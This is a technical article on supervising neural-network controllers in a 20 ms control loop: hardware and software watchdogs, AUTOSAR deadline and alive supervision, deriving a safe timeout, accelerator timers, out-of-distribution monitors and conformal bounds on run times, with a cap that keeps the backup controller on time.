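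A windowed watchdog also rejects signals that come too early. Suppose a fault makes the loop restart without waiting for the next sensor reading and complete a cycle every 8 ms. A plain timer would do nothing, because signals would arrive more often than required, but a windowed one would react to the first early signal.

The window cannot be very narrow, though. If the designers allow the network to finish at any time from 8 to 16 ms after each reading, the gap between two signals can be as short as 12 ms (a slow cycle followed by a fast one) or as long as 28 ms (the reverse). A narrower window would stop a healthy loop. And if the network slows down gradually, from 8 ms to 19 ms over several minutes, every gap stays close to 20 ms and the windowed watchdog misses the fault, because it measures how regular the signals are, not how long after its reading each command arrives.

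In a challenge-and-response scheme, the watchdog is usually a separate chip that sends the program a number and must receive the correct answer within a time limit. This catches a processor on which everything has stopped except an interrupt routine that keeps toggling the watchdog's signal line. Such a routine could keep resetting a simple timer but would be very unlikely to answer a changing challenge correctly. The scheme can also reveal some faults in the processor's arithmetic. But if the heartbeat thread calculates the answers, the watchdog still does not detect a hung network. Designers can prevent this by making the answer depend on a value that becomes available only when the network finishes.

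### Alive and deadline supervision

A vehicle computer runs many programs with different periods, and one hardware timer cannot supervise each of them. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023) therefore puts a software component, the Watchdog Manager, between the programs and the hardware. Programmers insert calls in their code, named checkpoints, which report to the Manager when the program reaches a certain place. The Manager uses these reports for alive supervision, deadline supervision and logical supervision, which checks the order of the steps. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Platform Health Management* (2025) has the same three mechanisms for its Adaptive Platform, which is meant for more powerful computers. Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*, an open-source library, also has all three.

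Alive supervision counts the reports from a checkpoint over a fixed period and checks that the count is within a set margin above or below an expected number. For the 20 ms loop, the designers might expect five reports in 100 ms and accept four to six. A network that slows to one command every 40 ms sends two or three reports and fails the check. A single command that takes 27 ms passes, because the count stays within the margin.

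The Manager checks the count only at the end of each period, so it can also be slow to detect a complete stop. If the network hangs just after its fourth report, that period still passes, and the Manager detects the fault at the end of the next one, 100 ms later. By then the loop has missed six commands. Developers can also let the Manager tolerate several failed periods before it treats the failure as final, which adds to the delay.

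Deadline supervision measures the time between a start checkpoint and an end checkpoint and compares it with a minimum and a maximum. A maximum of 16 ms catches the command that takes 27 ms. If the software library that runs the network fails to load its input and returns an error after 0.1 ms, a minimum of 5 ms catches the failure even if the program ignores the error.

Until 2019 the Manager compared the times only when the program reached the end checkpoint, so deadline supervision could miss a network that never finished. AUTOSAR then added timeout detection, which developers have to switch on. The Manager periodically runs a function that checks for computations that have started but not ended.

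Even with timeout detection, deadline supervision can miss a program that repeatedly restarts without finishing. If a program reaches the start checkpoint twice without reaching the end checkpoint, the new start time replaces the old one, and AUTOSAR does not count this as an error. For example, if error-handling code restarted a stuck network after 15 ms each time, the network could keep failing indefinitely without exceeding the 16 ms limit. Alive supervision of the end checkpoint would detect this, because the program would never report reaching it.

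The Watchdog Manager also cannot supervise what happens inside a library, because libraries cannot call it. This matters particularly for neural controllers, since most programs run their networks through a library. The checkpoints have to go before and after the library call, so they can show that the network is late but not which part caused the delay.

The Manager can also fail, and the hardware watchdog covers this case. Each time the Manager runs, it sets a counter. A driver lowers the counter by one each time it signals the hardware watchdog, and stops signalling when the count reaches zero. If the Manager sets the counter to 5, the driver signals every 10 ms and the watchdog waits 20 ms for a signal, the watchdog resets the computer about 70 ms after the Manager last ran. The loop would have missed at least three deadlines by then, and the computer would still have to restart. The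 hardware watchdog is therefore a last resort, and the system needs a faster way to get a command from the backup controller.

A Manager that runs on time but makes wrong decisions, perhaps because a memory fault has changed one of its limits, would continue to set the counter. AUTOSAR suggests that developers may need checkpoints inside the Manager to catch this. Eclipse S-CORE monitors its Health Monitor only with alive supervision, which would not detect the same fault. AUTOSAR has not yet specified a setting for how often the Adaptive Platform's health manager reports to the hardware watchdog, so whoever builds the system has to decide.

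### The latest safe timeout

The maximum for deadline supervision follows from the deadline and the time that the backup needs. All times count from the arrival of the sensor reading. Let D be the deadline, P the longest delay before the monitor notices that the timeout has passed, B the backup controller's WCET, and S the longest time needed to switch to the backup and deliver its command to the actuators. If the timeout T expires and the network has not finished, the monitor notices by T + P. The backup has a command ready by T + P + B, and the actuators receive it by T + P + B + S. This must be no later than the deadline, so

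T ≤ D − P − S − B

In the running example, the monitor checks every millisecond, and switching and actuation take another millisecond, so the latest safe timeout is 20 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 16 ms. The backup then starts by 17 ms, which is 1 ms earlier than it could if switching and actuation took no time.

The network's worst-case response time sets the lower limit on the timeout. If that is 14 ms, any timeout from 14 to 16 ms works. If it is 17 ms, no timeout satisfies both conditions, and the designers have to speed something up or accept that the backup will sometimes replace a command the network was about to deliver.

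Each quantity subtracted from D must be an upper bound. The backup's 2 ms is especially doubtful because the network is probably still running when the timeout expires and competing with the backup for memory. If this slows the backup's computation to 3.5 ms, the latest safe timeout falls to 14.5 ms. The designers can stop the network first, but S must then include the time this takes.

The checking interval matters even more. AUTOSAR's Manager detects timeouts through a function that runs periodically. According to the specification, developers should choose the period carefully and expect late detection if the function runs irregularly. If the function ran every 10 ms, the latest safe timeout would be 20 − 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 ms, which is shorter than the 8 ms the network usually takes. A hardware timer that interrupts the processor as soon as it expires reduces the checking interval P to almost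 zero and allows a timeout of about 17 ms.

The timer also has to start when the reading arrives. If programmers put the start checkpoint just before the call to the network, the measurement leaves out the time the reading spent waiting. For example, if the network starts 9 ms after the reading arrived because another program was using the accelerator, a 16 ms timeout does not expire until 25 ms after the arrival.

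The backup can instead run in parallel with the network, on its own processor core and using the same reading. Its command is ready after 2 ms and stays available in case the system needs it. The formula then no longer includes B, and the latest safe timeout becomes 18 ms. This requires an extra computation 50 times a second, and the loop discards nearly every result.

With only one core, the program can run the backup first and start the network 2 ms later. The network still has 16 ms to compute, from 2 ms to 18 ms. The backup's command is already available when the network fails, so a hung network cannot delay it by keeping the processor busy.

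### What a shorter timeout costs

A timeout shorter than the latest safe one gives earlier warning of a real failure, but it also stops runs that would have finished in time. Suppose a long series of measurements of the 8 ms network showed the following:

| Timeout | Runs that take longer | One alarm every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1 in 1,000 | 20 seconds |
| 12 ms | 1 in 100,000 | 33 minutes |
| 16 ms | 1 in 10 million | 56 hours |

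With the 10 ms timeout, 9,999 of every 10,000 alarms would be false, because the network would have delivered its command by 16 ms. When the network really has hung, the backup's command reaches the actuators by 14 ms instead of 20 ms. Those 6 ms would help the robot arm only slightly, and the shorter timeout would give it a cruder command every 20 seconds. If each alarm also restarted the accelerator, the loop would perform much worse than with the longer timeout.

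A timeout chosen on an otherwise idle machine can work very badly when other programs are running. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (Swami and Chougule, 2026) reports run times for an image classifier, MobileNetV2, on the graphics processor of a Jetson Orin Nano, first undisturbed and then alongside programs that used memory or storage heavily. The table gives the times in milliseconds. The 99th percentile, the time that 1% of runs exceed, is the average over several series of 100 runs.

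| Load | Runs | Average | 99th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 3.92 |
| Light memory use | 2,000 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 6.79 |
| Storage writes | 300 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.88 |

Without the added load, a timeout of 1.3 ms would stop about one run in a hundred. Under the light memory load, the average run takes longer than that, so the backup would take over in most cycles even though nothing was wrong with the network. A timeout of 4 ms would allow every run without the added load, but would stop at least one of the 2,000 runs under memory load. The loop can safely wait 16 ms for this network, so a 4 ms timeout would cause false alarms for very little benefit.

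The same classifier running on the main processor took 171 ms on average without added load, but times varied widely between runs, and the slowest took 250 ms. In one of the five series under memory load, the times clustered around 198 ms, and the slowest run took 206 ms. A timeout of 250 ms would therefore have missed a slowdown of about 16% in the average. If a controller also records how much time is left in each cycle, engineers can find a slowdown like this before it uses up the margin.

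### Timers inside an accelerator

Timers inside the accelerator can show where the computation has stopped, which a timeout around the whole network cannot do, and they can detect some failures much sooner. *System and Method for Handling Errors in a Vehicle Neural Network Processor* (Hsiong, Talpes and colleagues, 2021), a patent granted to Tesla, describes a set of such timers. The patent is not evidence that any car uses the design.

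The lowest level consists of idle timers for separate blocks of the accelerator. One measures the time since the processor last received data, another the time since it last sent data, and a third the time since its compute engine last executed an instruction. Each timer counts down in clock cycles, resets whenever its block is active, and raises an error if it reaches zero.

Idle timers catch a block that has frozen, for example while waiting for data that never arrive from memory, but they miss a block that is busy without making progress. If a corrupted loop counter makes the compute engine repeat the same calculation endlessly, every instruction resets the engine's idle timer. A further timer therefore limits the time for each layer, and another limits the time for the whole network.

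Suppose the 8 ms network has 20 layers that take 0.4 ms each, and the layer timer allows 0.8 ms. If the third layer hangs, the timer expires 1.6 ms after the network started, whereas a timeout on the whole network would not expire until 16 ms. Here the layer timer also limits the total time to 20 × 0.8 ms = 16 ms, provided that no time passes between layers.

Real layers differ much more in size. A single limit for all of them must be longer than the slowest layer takes, perhaps 2 ms. Twenty layers could then take up to 40 ms without any of them exceeding the limit, and only the timer for the whole network would catch the delay. Separate limits for each layer would avoid this, but engineers would have to work them out again whenever they changed the network.

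The patent's example limit for the whole network is one billion clock cycles, which at 1 GHz is one second, or 50 iterations of the 20 ms loop. Hsiong and colleagues also note that a fast-moving vehicle's sensor data can be out of date within a few hundredths of a second. A timer with a one-second limit can therefore detect a hang but cannot enforce a control deadline. At 1 GHz, a 16 ms limit would be 16 million clock cycles.

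All the timers feed one timeout signal, and the reaction the patent prescribes depends on whether the chip is still under test, not on which timer expired. During testing, the processor pauses in a debug mode so that engineers can inspect its internal state and run instructions one at a time. In a production car, the system terminates the network and reboots the processor, because the priority is to get it working again and there is normally no engineer present to investigate.

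The accelerator handles other errors differently. If it detects corrupted data, it lets the computation finish but marks the result as tainted, and the rest of the system ignores it. Hsiong and colleagues argue that a car which processes tens or hundreds of images a second can skip one occasionally. If the program contains an invalid instruction, the accelerator stops the network without rebooting, so that the system can reload the program. A reboot after a timeout is much more disruptive and would probably take many 20 ms cycles, during which the backup controller would have to supply the commands.

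### Whether the monitor's clock can be trusted

A 16 ms timeout protects the loop only if the monitor measures time correctly. AUTOSAR's deadline supervision reads a counter in the operating system and converts its ticks into seconds using a fixed setting. If the same oscillator drives this counter and the processor, a fault that halves the oscillator's frequency slows both equally. The network then takes 16 ms instead of 8, but the counter still shows 8 ms. The loop slows to 25 cycles a second while the robot arm swings as fast as before, and all the times in the monitor's records look normal. The accelerator's timers would have the same weakness if they counted cycles of the clock that drives the computation.

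Coarse ticks cause a smaller error. If the counter advances once every millisecond, the measured time can be almost 1 ms shorter than the real time, so the designers should set the maximum to 15 ms to keep the real time under 16 ms.

A monitor with a correct clock can also fail because something prevents it from running. AUTOSAR warns that if anything blocks the Watchdog Manager's periodic function, alive supervision and timeout detection both stop, leaving only the hardware watchdog's reset. A stuck interrupt routine can block the function, because ordinary tasks, including this one, have to wait until the routine ends.

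Swami and Chougule compared a Jetson computer's own timing of a neural network with measurements from an external instrument. Their program switched an output pin on just before each run of the network and off just after it, and also logged each time with its own clock. A logic analyser, which records when electrical signals change, sampled the pin ten million times a second. A long pulse marked the start of each series so that the researchers could match the two records. In an early version this pulse lasted 200 ms, and some runs on the main processor took as long. The analysis treated those runs as markers and matched the wrong times, with no obvious sign of error, until the researchers lengthened the marker to one second.

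Swami and Chougule found that the software log and the analyser's record agreed to within the analyser's resolution in 35 series of 100 runs, with no added load or under light memory load. The records differed when another program wrote heavily to storage. In each of three such series with the network on the graphics processor, the software log showed 100 completed runs with plausible times. The analyser recorded only the marker in the first series, about 60 of the 100 runs in the second, and nothing in the third.

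This is weak evidence against software clocks, because the external record lost the data and nothing in the results suggests that the software's times were wrong. The researchers do not know the cause. The storage load may have disturbed the Jetson's control of the pin, or the computer that saved the analyser's data may have failed to keep up. Three series are too few to give a failure rate. The experiment does show that a software log can be complete and plausible when another part of the timing equipment has failed, and that the program could not detect this failure from its own measurements.

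If the pin stopped changing, a watchdog connected to it would switch to the backup controller even though the network was working. If the recording computer lost the data instead, the watchdog would have received every signal and done nothing. An independent clock therefore doesn't make a monitor fully independent if the signal it times still passes through the supervised computer.

The main reason to use an independent clock is that its failures are usually safer. If an external watchdog loses a signal, the system switches to the backup unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but usually safe. If the monitor shares a clock with the controller and that clock runs slow, late commands reach the plant without triggering a response. A watchdog with its own oscillator avoids this second failure and keeps counting if the processor's clock stops.

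Comparing two clocks can also reveal a timing fault. Swami and Chougule suggest comparing independent time sources, or testing whether the recorded intervals add up to the total elapsed time. In the 20 ms loop, 50 periods on the controller's clock should last one second on the watchdog's. A mismatch doesn't show which clock is wrong, so the safe response is to treat any large disagreement as a fault.

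Independent oscillators have errors too, and the cheap ones inside microcontrollers can be wrong by several per cent. Suppose the watchdog's clock may run up to 10% slow or fast. A nominal 16 ms timeout could then last 17.8 ms, too long for the backup to meet the deadline, so the designers would have to set the timeout to a nominal 14.4 ms. When the clock runs fast, that timeout expires after only 13.1 ms. To avoid false alarms, the network must therefore always finish within 13.1 ms, nearly 3 ms less than the 16 ms an accurate clock would allow.

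## Timeouts that depend on training coverage or on the input

With a fixed timeout, the 20 ms loop waits up to 16 ms for the network, whatever the sensors measure. The program can instead use an input-dependent timeout, which it chooses for each input from either the input's features, such as the number of cars in a camera image, or its training coverage, which is how densely the training data populate the region around that input.

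Designers may vary the timeout with the input for two reasons. First, the computation time may be predictable from the input. Suppose an object detector needs 6 ms for an empty road and 14 ms for a crowded junction. If it is still running after 9 ms on an empty road, something has probably gone wrong, and the program can start the backup controller 7 ms earlier than a fixed 16 ms timeout would. Second, the network's command may not be worth waiting for. If the training data contained nothing like the current input, the command may be little better than a guess, and the backup's cruder command may be safer even when the network would have finished on time.

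### Quick answers to unfamiliar inputs

The 8 ms network in the running example performs the same operations for every reading, so the reading does not help predict its run time. Only poor training coverage could justify a shorter timeout, and a timer is an odd way to handle poor coverage.

Suppose the program cuts the limit from 16 ms to 10 ms whenever coverage is low. The network still finishes in about 8 ms, and its bad command goes to the actuators. If one run in 1,000 takes longer than 10 ms, the shorter limit stops one unfamiliar input in 1,000, and caches and other programs determine which one, regardless of how bad the command is. A 4 ms limit would keep the bad commands out by stopping every run on an unfamiliar input, but this is equivalent to rejecting the input, which the program could do without a timer.

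A network trained only on dry roads produces a steering angle for a snow-covered road as quickly as for a dry one. When the run time varies, an unfamiliar input may take less time, as with the lane detector that sped up in heavy rain because it found fewer candidate lanes. A coverage check must therefore be able to reject a command that has already arrived, as well as shorten the timeout for one that hasn't.

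Shortening the wait can still help. If the coverage check finishes after 1 ms and triggers the switch directly, the backup's command can reach the actuators at 4 ms, after 2 ms of computing and 1 ms of switching. If the program instead waits for the network's command and discards it at 8 ms, the backup's command arrives at 11 ms. The 7 ms difference matters little for the robot arm but could matter for a faster plant.

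### Stored activation patterns

To measure coverage, engineers need a definition of similarity. Many monitors compare activations (the output values of neurons) in one of the network's last layers, where neurons tend to respond to larger features of the scene. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because two pictures of the same junction can differ in almost every pixel.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each activation to one bit: 1 if the neuron's output is above zero and 0 otherwise. Their monitor is for classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of several classes. After training, the engineers build it as follows:

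1. Create an empty set of patterns for each class.
2. Run every training image through the network. If the network assigns the image to its correct class, add the bit pattern of the monitored layer to that class's set. Skip the image otherwise.
3. Enlarge each set by adding every pattern that differs in exactly one bit from a pattern already in it.
4. Repeat step 3 until it has run γ times, where γ is a number the engineers choose.

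In operation, the network classifies each new image, and the monitor looks up the image's pattern in the set for that class. If the pattern is missing, the monitor raises a warning. In one of the paper's examples, the network misclassifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor raises a warning because no car produced the scooter's pattern in training.

The final set contains every pattern within Hamming distance γ of one seen in training, meaning every pattern that differs from a training pattern in at most γ bits. For example, if training produced only the pattern 001 and γ = 1, the set also contains 101, 011 and 000. For a layer of 40 neurons and γ = 2, a single training pattern produces a set of 821 patterns.

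Cheng and colleagues store each set of patterns as a binary decision diagram, a branching structure that tests one bit at a time. Even when a set is very large, a lookup needs at most one test per neuron, so engineers can easily bound its execution time. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers engineers monitor only the neurons that most influence the chosen class.

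The researchers tested the monitor on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs. For the signs, they built the monitor only for the stop sign and used a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

| Test | γ | Images with a warning | Share of those that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
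| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A larger γ makes warnings rarer and more often justified, but the monitor misses more errors. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of all images. Multiplying the two columns shows that the warnings covered about 69% of these errors with γ = 0, but only about 16% with γ = 2, because the monitor accepted the patterns of the other misclassified digits as familiar. At 50 cycles a second, γ = 0 would produce nearly four warnings a second on ordinary inputs, and γ = 2 would produce one every 3.3 seconds.

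Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning always means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within distance γ. They expect this certainty to make the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. But the certainty applies only to the training data. At γ = 2, the digit network was right in about two thirds of the cases that triggered a warning.

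### Boxes around activations

Storing a single bit per neuron discards the strength of each activation. Box monitors instead store the smallest and largest value that each neuron produced in training. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, and an input counts as unfamiliar if any neuron's value falls outside its range. The check takes two comparisons per neuron.

One large box can enclose a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons and five training points. At three of the points, the first neuron's value is at most 0.2 and the second's is at least 0.5. At the other two, the first is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.3. A single box around all five points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in one direction and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the other. It contains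 the point (0.6, 0.7), although no training point lies near it. If engineers first sort the training points into two clusters and draw a box around each cluster, (0.6, 0.7) falls outside both boxes.

Wu and colleagues measure how much tighter the small boxes are by dividing the large box into a 5 × 5 grid, with one row and one column per training point. The two small boxes touch 4 and 3 cells, so they cover 7/25, or 0.28, of the large one. This number describes how coarse the monitor is, not the training coverage of any particular input.

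They also build a second set of boxes from the inputs that the network got wrong. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in the boxes for correct decisions, labels one that falls in both kinds as uncertain, and rejects everything else. A controller could, for instance, wait the full 16 ms after an acceptance and start the backup immediately after a rejection. For an uncertain input, it could start the backup while still waiting for the network.

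Small changes in lighting can push the activations for a familiar scene just outside a box. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. For each training image, he calculated the range of activations that any disturbance up to a chosen size could cause, and built the monitor from these ranges instead of single values. The monitor then provably raises no warning for an input within that distance of a training image. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

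At 50 cycles a second, false alarms would come every 3 seconds at the worse rate and every 16 seconds at the better one. Even at the better rate, the monitor would needlessly hand control to the backup several times a minute. Cheng also found monitors with no false alarms, but they raised very few warnings.

Engineers have to repeat such tests whenever they retrain the network. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs after every tenth pass through the training data. It reports that very small changes in a network could significantly change the detection without greatly affecting the network's accuracy.

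### Autoencoders that screen the input

Monitors that read activations near the output have a drawback for setting timeouts, because the network has nearly finished by the time those activations exist. If the monitored layer comes 7.5 ms into an 8 ms computation, a warning can prevent the command from reaching the actuators, but it shortens the wait by at most 0.5 ms. A check meant to shorten the wait has to work on the input or an early layer.

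An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then reconstruct the input from them, can roughly measure how far an input is from the training data. It usually reconstructs inputs like its training data well and others badly, so a larger reconstruction error suggests a greater distance. In *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, Bui and Marks (2020) placed an autoencoder in front of a digit classifier and called it a watchdog, although it contains no timer. On a scale from 0 to 28, the average error was about 2.4 for digits and 7.9 for pictures of clothing.

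A threshold between these averages would separate most digits from most clothes, but this is an easy test. A controller is more likely to meet subtler differences, such as a familiar road in unfamiliar light. Bui and Marks also note that a foreign input can lie close to the training data, so the autoencoder reconstructs it well and gives no warning. The autoencoder also needs computing time and may compete with the main network for the accelerator.

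To reduce false alarms, a monitor can require evidence from several cycles. The detector in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce many slightly different reconstructions of the same input. For each reconstruction, the detector calculates what share of its calibration examples look at least as strange. It combines these shares into one number, M, which is large when the input is unusual, and keeps a running score:

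Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ₋₁ − δ)

The constant δ makes the score fall back towards zero during ordinary cycles, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose δ is 2, the threshold is 20, and an unfamiliar scene gives M = 10 in every cycle. The score then rises by 8 per cycle, and the alarm comes 60 ms after the first unfamiliar reading. This is too late to set the timeout for that reading, but the alarm could be used to decide to leave the backup in control for a while.

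### A scheme assembled from parts

No published controller appears to set its timeout by training coverage. A designer who wanted one would have to combine a coverage monitor with a timer and test the combination from scratch. The title of the patent *Neural Watchdog* (2016) suggests such a combination, but its abstract describes only monitoring a network's activity and triggering an exception when a certain condition occurs.

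The closest match is probably the controller in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024). It uses model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly planning a short sequence of commands with a model of the plant. When a measure of unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold, the controller switches to a more conservative version of the planning problem. Training coverage therefore affects how cautiously it plans, but not its timeout.

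Recent work on timing has left out training coverage. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network to balance an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. The network runs under Linux, and a monitor in an isolated part of the same computer checks every 2 ms whether a fresh command has arrived. The monitor also checks whether the backup controller could still recover the pendulum from its current position and speed. Nesti and colleagues leave detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work.

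### Predicting which runs will time out

Predicting run times from the input has a longer history, mostly outside control. A recent example comes from neural network verification, where a program tries to prove, say, that no slight change to an image can alter the class a network assigns to it. Some proofs take seconds, while others are still unfinished when the time limit expires. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained a model to recognise early which runs would not finish in time.

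The verification programs split each problem into smaller ones until they can settle them all. The model uses features of the original problem, such as how clearly the network's chosen class outscored the others, and signs of progress, such as the share of subproblems already proved. Every 10 seconds, it predicts whether the program will reach the 600-second limit without finishing. If its confidence that the program won't finish in time exceeds 99%, the model stops the run and records the result as unknown.

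This reduced the total running time by 64% on average, and the programs still solved nearly as many problems. Among runs that lasted longer than 10 seconds, the model correctly stopped an average of 84% of those that would have timed out and wrongly stopped an average of 5% of those that would have succeeded. It did worse in some cases. With one verification program, it wrongly stopped 53% of the solvable runs on one set of problems, probably because few problems there took longer than 10 seconds to solve, so the model had little to learn from. Kaulen and colleagues evaluated the method by replaying recorded runs.

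Unlike a verification program, which can leave a question open if it stops too soon, a controller must still send a command. Checking every 10 seconds is also far too slow for a 20 ms loop. Two features of the method also apply to controllers. The first is that signs of progress can improve a prediction, so a controller that generates its command token by token could use the number of tokens produced so far. The second is that the model can stop a run before 600 seconds but cannot extend that limit.

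Predicting the run time itself is harder on shared hardware. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) states that inference times vary considerably and randomly across networks and devices, and considers two earlier prediction methods too imprecise for time-critical tasks. Any timeout based on a prediction therefore needs a margin.

### How many past runs a timeout needs

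Engineers who set the timeout to the longest run time recorded over n cycles can bound the chance that the next run exceeds it, even if they do not know the shape of the distribution. The bound requires the n recorded times and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) states this condition formally. Independent runs under constant conditions satisfy it.

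The longest of the n + 1 times is then equally likely to be in any position. The next run exceeds every past run only if the longest time is in the last position, so

P(next time > longest of n past times) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

The two sides are equal if ties cannot occur. The same argument works for a lower limit. The next time is at or below the k-th shortest past time with probability at least k/(n + 1). If the designers accept an early switch to the backup in one cycle out of 1,000, they can sort 10,000 past times and use the 9,991st shortest as the limit. This is the basic form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn past errors or measurements into limits for new ones. As *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, calculating the limit takes little more than sorting, and engineers can do it before the loop starts.

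With 10,000 samples and the longest time as the timeout, the bound is 1 in 10,001. At 50 cycles a second, this permits about one overrun every 200 seconds. Such a guarantee can be weak. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues took 10,000 samples of the delay between sending the state and receiving the network's command. The longest was 3.98 ms, just inside the 4 ms control period, but at 250 cycles a second the bound still permits about one late command every 40 seconds.

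The figure of 200 seconds is an average over all the sets of 10,000 samples that the engineers might have collected. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to delivery times, also describes its guarantee as an average over calibration and test examples. The engineers have only one set, and it may have missed the slow runs by chance. If the runs are independent, the chance that the true overrun rate exceeds p is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, the chance that the rate exceeds 3 in 10,000, or one overrun every 67 seconds, is therefore at most about 5%.

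Input-dependent timeouts make the shortage of samples worse. Suppose the engineers sort their inputs into 100 equal groups and give each its own timeout. Each timeout is based on only 100 samples, and the bound rises to 1 in 101, or about one overrun every 2 seconds. To get back to one every 200 seconds, they would need 10,000 samples in each group, or a million in total. Collecting that many takes more than five and a half hours, even if the inputs spread evenly over the groups.

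Groups of inputs rarely have enough past runs for a tight bound, and unfamiliar inputs by definition have the fewest. With three past runs, the chance that the next run takes longer than all of them can only be bounded at 1 in 4. Low coverage therefore makes both the network's command and the estimate of its run time less reliable.

Adding the same margin to every prediction avoids dividing the samples. *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization* (2025) adds a margin, taken from past prediction errors, to the predicted cost of each database query. In the control loop, a model might predict 6 ms for an empty road and 12 ms for a crowded junction. If its largest underestimate in 10,000 separate test runs was 1.5 ms, the timeouts are 7.5 and 13.5 ms, and the bound of 1 in 10,001 still applies.

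But the bound holds only on average over all inputs. If crowded junctions make up 1% of the inputs, they could cause all the overruns, about one per 100 inputs, without violating it. Calculating a local margin for each new input from the most similar past inputs would help, but this takes time in every cycle. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) compares the two approaches. The time for a shared margin hardly changed with the number of stored examples, while the time for local margins grew because the program must compute the distance to every example.

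Comparing a new input with the stored examples could easily take more computation than running the controller. If the program stores 10,000 examples with 256 activations each, comparing an input with all of them takes 2.56 million multiplications, about 37 times as many as the small spacecraft controller needs to compute its command.

### When conditions change

All these bounds hold only if the next run happens under the same conditions as the past ones. If the engineers collect 10,000 run times on an idle computer and another program then starts competing for memory, the next run is much more likely to be the longest. A drop in the chip's clock speed has the same effect. More samples from the idle computer would not help, because they would only describe the old conditions more precisely.

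Control loops can violate exchangeability even in normal operation. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) names correlation over time as a common cause. Consecutive camera images show almost the same scene, and a hot chip stays hot for many cycles, so slow runs tend to cluster. *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees* (2025) studies inference under a strict per-frame deadline and assumes that inputs are independent across frames. A designer would have to check that assumption before applying the paper's guarantees to a vehicle.

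The choice of what to calibrate can make a bound less sensitive to change. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) illustrates this for the positions a system can reach, rather than for run times. Its proposed method stayed above the 95% target success rate when the researchers changed the starting states and the controller. Two other methods fell below the target in these tests, although one of them still reached 97% with one of the new controllers. The scores of those two methods depend on the system's position, whereas the new method's score depends on the controller only through errors in the model of the system.

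This suggests calibrating timeouts on the error in a predicted run time instead of on the run time itself. If a detector takes longer when there are more cars, heavier traffic increases its run times but may barely change the prediction errors. Interference from another program would still invalidate the margin, unless the prediction accounts for the computer's load.

Another option is to set the timeout from recent runs only. *DARIS* (2025), a scheduler for several networks on one graphics processor, estimates each network's execution time from its longest recent run. This estimate is deliberately more optimistic than a long-term maximum and is intended for systems that can tolerate some missed deadlines. A short window adapts quickly but contains few samples. With the last 50 runs of the 20 ms loop, the bound permits about one overrun a second.

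A timeout based on recent run times can also adapt to a fault. If the network slows gradually from 8 ms to 19 ms, each run takes only slightly longer than the last. A limit set slightly above the recent maximum rises with the run time, so the timeout never expires, even when the command arrives too late for the backup to replace it.

### Capping the timeout

The designers can prevent this with a fixed upper limit. Let T̂(x) be the timeout that the prediction or coverage estimate suggests for input x, and let T_safe be the latest safe timeout, 16 ms in the example. The controller uses

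T(x) = min(T̂(x), T_safe)

P, B and S again stand for the longest times to notice the timeout, run the backup and deliver its command, which therefore reaches the actuators no later than

T(x) + P + B + S ≤ T_safe + P + B + S ≤ D

or 16 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 20 ms. Nothing in this argument depends on T̂(x). If a faulty estimate suggests waiting an hour, the controller waits 16 ms. If it suggests zero in every cycle, the backup controls the arm permanently, which may be clumsy but is never late.

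The guarantee holds only if the hard timer starts when the reading arrives, not after the coverage check. Suppose the program starts the 16 ms timer after the check. If the check usually takes 1 ms but once takes 7 ms, the timer expires 23 ms after the reading arrives, and the backup's command can come as late as 27 ms after the reading.

The safest arrangement uses two timers. When the reading arrives, the program starts the hard timer, which expires after 16 ms and which the coverage check cannot stop or postpone. When the check finishes, it may start a second timer that expires earlier. The backup takes over as soon as either timer expires, or at once if the check returns a limit that has already passed. If the check crashes or never finishes, the hard timer still expires. A single timer would have to be set to the minimum of the two limits, and if the check's calculation failed and returned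 the floating-point value "not a number", carelessly written code could return that value as the minimum instead of 16.

The check must not slow the backup either, for instance by competing with it for memory. The timer's interrupt needs priority over the check, because otherwise a stuck check could keep the processor from responding when the timer expires.

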